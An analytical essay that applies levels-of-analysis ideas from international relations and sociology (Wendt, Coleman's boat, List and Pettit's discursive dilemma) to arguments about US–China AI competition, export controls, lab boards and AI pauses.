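In *The agent-structure problem in international relations theory* (1987), the political scientist Alexander Wendt argued that Waltz and his followers took states as given and asked how the system limited their choices. World-system theory instead began with the world economy and explained states as its products. Wendt thought that each approach missed half of the relationship, because states create the system by how they act and the system also shapes what kind of actors they are.

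He called "as if" reasoning untenable, although he admitted in a note that this was contentious. One reason to agree is that a theory in which states merely act as if they wanted something can't explain why they want it or what would make them stop. An American official who takes it as fixed that China wants superintelligence first has no way to ask whether American chip controls are strengthening the people in Beijing who want that.

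Wendt still assumed, like Waltz, that the state is an agent, partly because the rules of the state system make each state a unit that chooses and is responsible for its choices. Corporate law similarly makes a company a unit that can own property, sign contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. But Wendt also allowed that the state can be seen as a structure of authority within which officials act. "The United States" is a good subject for a sentence about who broke a treaty, but a much worse one for a sentence about who decided to train a model.

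### Coleman's boat

Many sociologists want any claim about a society to come with an account of how people's actions made it true. In the 1980s, the American sociologist James Coleman drew a diagram for this, usually called Coleman's boat because of its shape. According to Ylikoski (2021), in *Understanding the Coleman boat*, the diagram spread widely only after other sociologists adapted it in 1998.

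*Causal pathways through Coleman's boat* (2012) explains the layout of Coleman's diagram. Large-scale facts are at the top, individuals are at the bottom, and arrows show how one thing might cause another. A claim that one large-scale fact caused another is an arrow straight across the top. Coleman wanted the explanation to go down from the first fact to people's situations, along the bottom to what they did, and back up to the second fact.

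In the claim that American chip controls made Chinese AI stronger, the export rules of October 2022 are the fact at the top left, and a smaller American lead is the supposed result at the top right.

There is good evidence for the arrow down, from the rules to the people at Chinese labs. Nvidia responded by designing the H800, a chip for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

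Along the bottom, DeepSeek's engineers got more out of the chips they had. They trained the model underlying R1 on about 2,000 H800s and arranged the work so that the chips spent less time waiting for data from each other. The evidence for this step is also fairly good, but every lab has reason to save on computing, so the engineers might have done some of this without the export controls.

The step from the engineers' success back up to a conclusion about the country is the weakest. DeepSeek published its methods, so American labs could use them too, and on more and better chips. The American lead could have shrunk, stayed the same or even grown. The chip shortage may also have slowed Chinese labs more than their ingenuity sped them up. The engineers' success alone can't show which country gained, because that requires comparing the labs of both.

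Singer asked for a translation between levels. The two sloping arrows in Coleman’s diagram show where that translation is needed, but drawing them doesn't supply it. *Explanation in Sociology and Coleman’s Diagram* (2026) explicitly distinguishes the diagram from a theory or an explanation.

Little (2012), in *Explanatory Autonomy and Coleman's Boat*, argues that claims about causes among organizations and institutions can be legitimate without being explained through individuals, and points to other sciences that work this way. A doctor can know that a drug lowers blood pressure without following each molecule. Protevi's notes give a social example from Émile Durkheim, who explained suicide rates partly by how many social ties people had, a factor that a researcher who collected only individual motives could miss.

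Little's position seems right for patterns that have held many times in many places. If a hundred countries had run AI races and most had cut safety testing, we could believe the two were connected without interviewing the engineers. But we have only one race and a handful of labs, so the best evidence available comes from tracing what people did.

Ray describes a compromise that keeps much of the simplicity of treating a state as one actor. Researchers studying why democracies seldom fight each other increasingly assume that leaders want above all to stay in power. Their theories assign this goal to a person rather than a state, and can explain why an elected president and a dictator respond differently to the same threat. A model of an AI race could likewise assign its payoffs to a president and a few chief executives instead of to "the state".

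### A board that disagrees with itself

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued that a group is an agent if it forms beliefs and goals of its own, acts on them, and keeps them reasonably consistent. Some companies and states pass this test, but a crowd doesn't, because it has no way to form a view or notice that its views conflict.

It is harder than it looks for a group to be consistent. Suppose an AI company's board has three members, a founder, a lawyer and an engineer. They have agreed to release a new model if it is both safe and lawful, and otherwise to hold it back. The founder thinks it is both. The lawyer thinks it is safe but not lawful, and the engineer thinks it is lawful but not safe.

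| | Is it safe? | Is it lawful? | Release it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founder | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lawyer | Yes | No | No |
| Engineer | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A board can reach inconsistent conclusions by majority vote even when each director is consistent. For example, the directors may all agree that the company should release a model if it is safe and lawful. One majority may then find the model safe and another find it lawful, while a third votes against releasing it. Legal scholars had noticed the same problem in courts with several judges before Pettit named it the discursive dilemma. It is therefore a fallacy of composition to assume that a group is consistent because its members are.

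If the board voted only on safety and lawfulness and then followed its own rule, it would release the model even though two of the three directors oppose release. If it voted only on release, it would hold the model back but couldn't explain why, because a majority would reject either possible reason. It could also let the engineer decide about safety and the lawyer about the law. It would then hold the model back, and the company's official position would be that the model is both unsafe and unlawful, which no director believes.

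List and Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem is general. No rule can guarantee that a group's views will be complete and consistent if the rule must also work for any consistent views the members hold, give every member equal weight, and settle each question in the same way using only the members' views on that question. The group has to give up at least one of these requirements, for example by treating some questions as more basic than others.

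So if a regulator asks whether the company believes its model is safe, the answer may depend on how the chair ran the meeting. A foreign intelligence agency that learned how the board had voted on safety and lawfulness would predict a release, but the company might not release the model.

List and Pettit see this as a reason to take some groups more seriously as agents. If the board follows a procedure even when the result goes against most directors, the company has a position of its own and can answer for it. So a company can be treated as one actor even when people inside it disagree. Meta's chief scientist and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, publicly took different sides in July, but Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes, so there was little doubt about who spoke for the company. OpenAI in November 2023 was a harder case. The board had the legal power to fire Sam Altman, but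 the staff had the practical power to bring him back, and for five days nobody could say with confidence what OpenAI wanted.

The AI industry, humanity and the international system have no comparable procedure, so by this test none of them is an agent.

### Are the levels themselves arbitrary?

Some critics question the whole idea of levels. Onuf (1995), in *Levels*, observes that schemes of levels have multiplied since Singer's article, so scholars who used to choose among levels now have to choose among schemes. He also asks whether a field organized into levels faithfully represents the world, and why people think in levels at all. He goes back as far as Aristotle and finds no simple answer.

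Many cases in AI have no obvious place in a four-level scheme of individuals, companies, states and the system. Google DeepMind is a lab inside a company inside a larger company, Alphabet. The European Union regulates AI without being a state. Thousands of volunteers improve open models without belonging to any organization that could agree to stop. Anyone who insists on assigning each case to a level will waste time on questions such as whether DeepMind or Alphabet is "the company".

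One answer is that levels are tools for investigation and needn't exist in the world as layers. On this view, a researcher picks out a social structure, such as a market or a ministry, and asks what effect it has on something else. A researcher can try to explain what DeepMind does in one study and treat DeepMind as part of the explanation for something else in another.

The criticism weakens the idea that levels form a ladder more than it weakens the charge of slippage. An argument that begins with Alphabet's shareholders and ends with British voters has a gap in it, whichever levels we assign them to. People can also slip without changing level, for example by assuming that Anthropic will do what OpenAI did. It is useful to ask who acts at each step and why that leads to the next.

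### When a change of level is sound

An organization can be treated as one actor when its leader can give an order, the people who receive it obey, and the leader can find out in time whether they have. OpenAI has a central system for cutting off a model's output, so the company is close to a single actor when it comes to switching models off. It is much less like one when researchers drift into automating their own work, because nobody gives an order. If Trump agreed to a pause, the United States would not necessarily pause, because, as Putnam argued, a leader's international agreements also need approval at home.

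Law can make companies follow a government's decision they disagree with, but only if it covers every competitor that matters and the penalty for breaking it exceeds the gain. A fine of $1 million won't slow a lab that expects to make $1 billion by going first. Law also lets us treat a company as one actor when its members disagree. If Anthropic signs a contract, the company has made a promise, even if half its staff think the contract is a mistake.

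Selection supports conclusions about which habits will be common after many rounds of competition. For example, it would support a forecast that most software companies will use AI managers in 2040 if companies with human managers suffered large and frequent losses of business. But selection is poor evidence about what one lab's board will do next month.

How a change in one part affects the whole depends on how the parts combine. A country's total computing power is the sum of what its companies and agencies have, so if one company doubles its computing power and nobody else's changes, the total rises. But the quality of a country's best model depends only on the leading lab. Suppose three American labs have models that score 10, 9 and 7 on some test. If the leading lab pauses, the others can soon overtake it, and the American frontier loses at most a little time. If the lab with a score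 of 7 pauses, the frontier is unaffected. The speaker who opposed a pause overlooked how little one lab's pause would delay the country's frontier.

Security against theft depends on the less secure of the two best labs, because a foreign spy who wants a model scoring about 9 can steal it from either. One lab can therefore spend heavily on security without making the country's technology much safer, even though that lab can keep the country in the lead by itself. A writer who says "American AI" in both cases will probably get one of them wrong.

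Finding a gap in an argument doesn't show that its conclusion is false. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be working on an atomic bomb. The letter cited as evidence that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czech mines, and that a senior German official's son worked at a Berlin institute that was repeating American experiments. The son's job was weak evidence of the state's plans, but the German army did take up uranium research that autumn. By 1942 the army no longer expected a bomb in time for the war, but the Americans didn't know this and kept racing.
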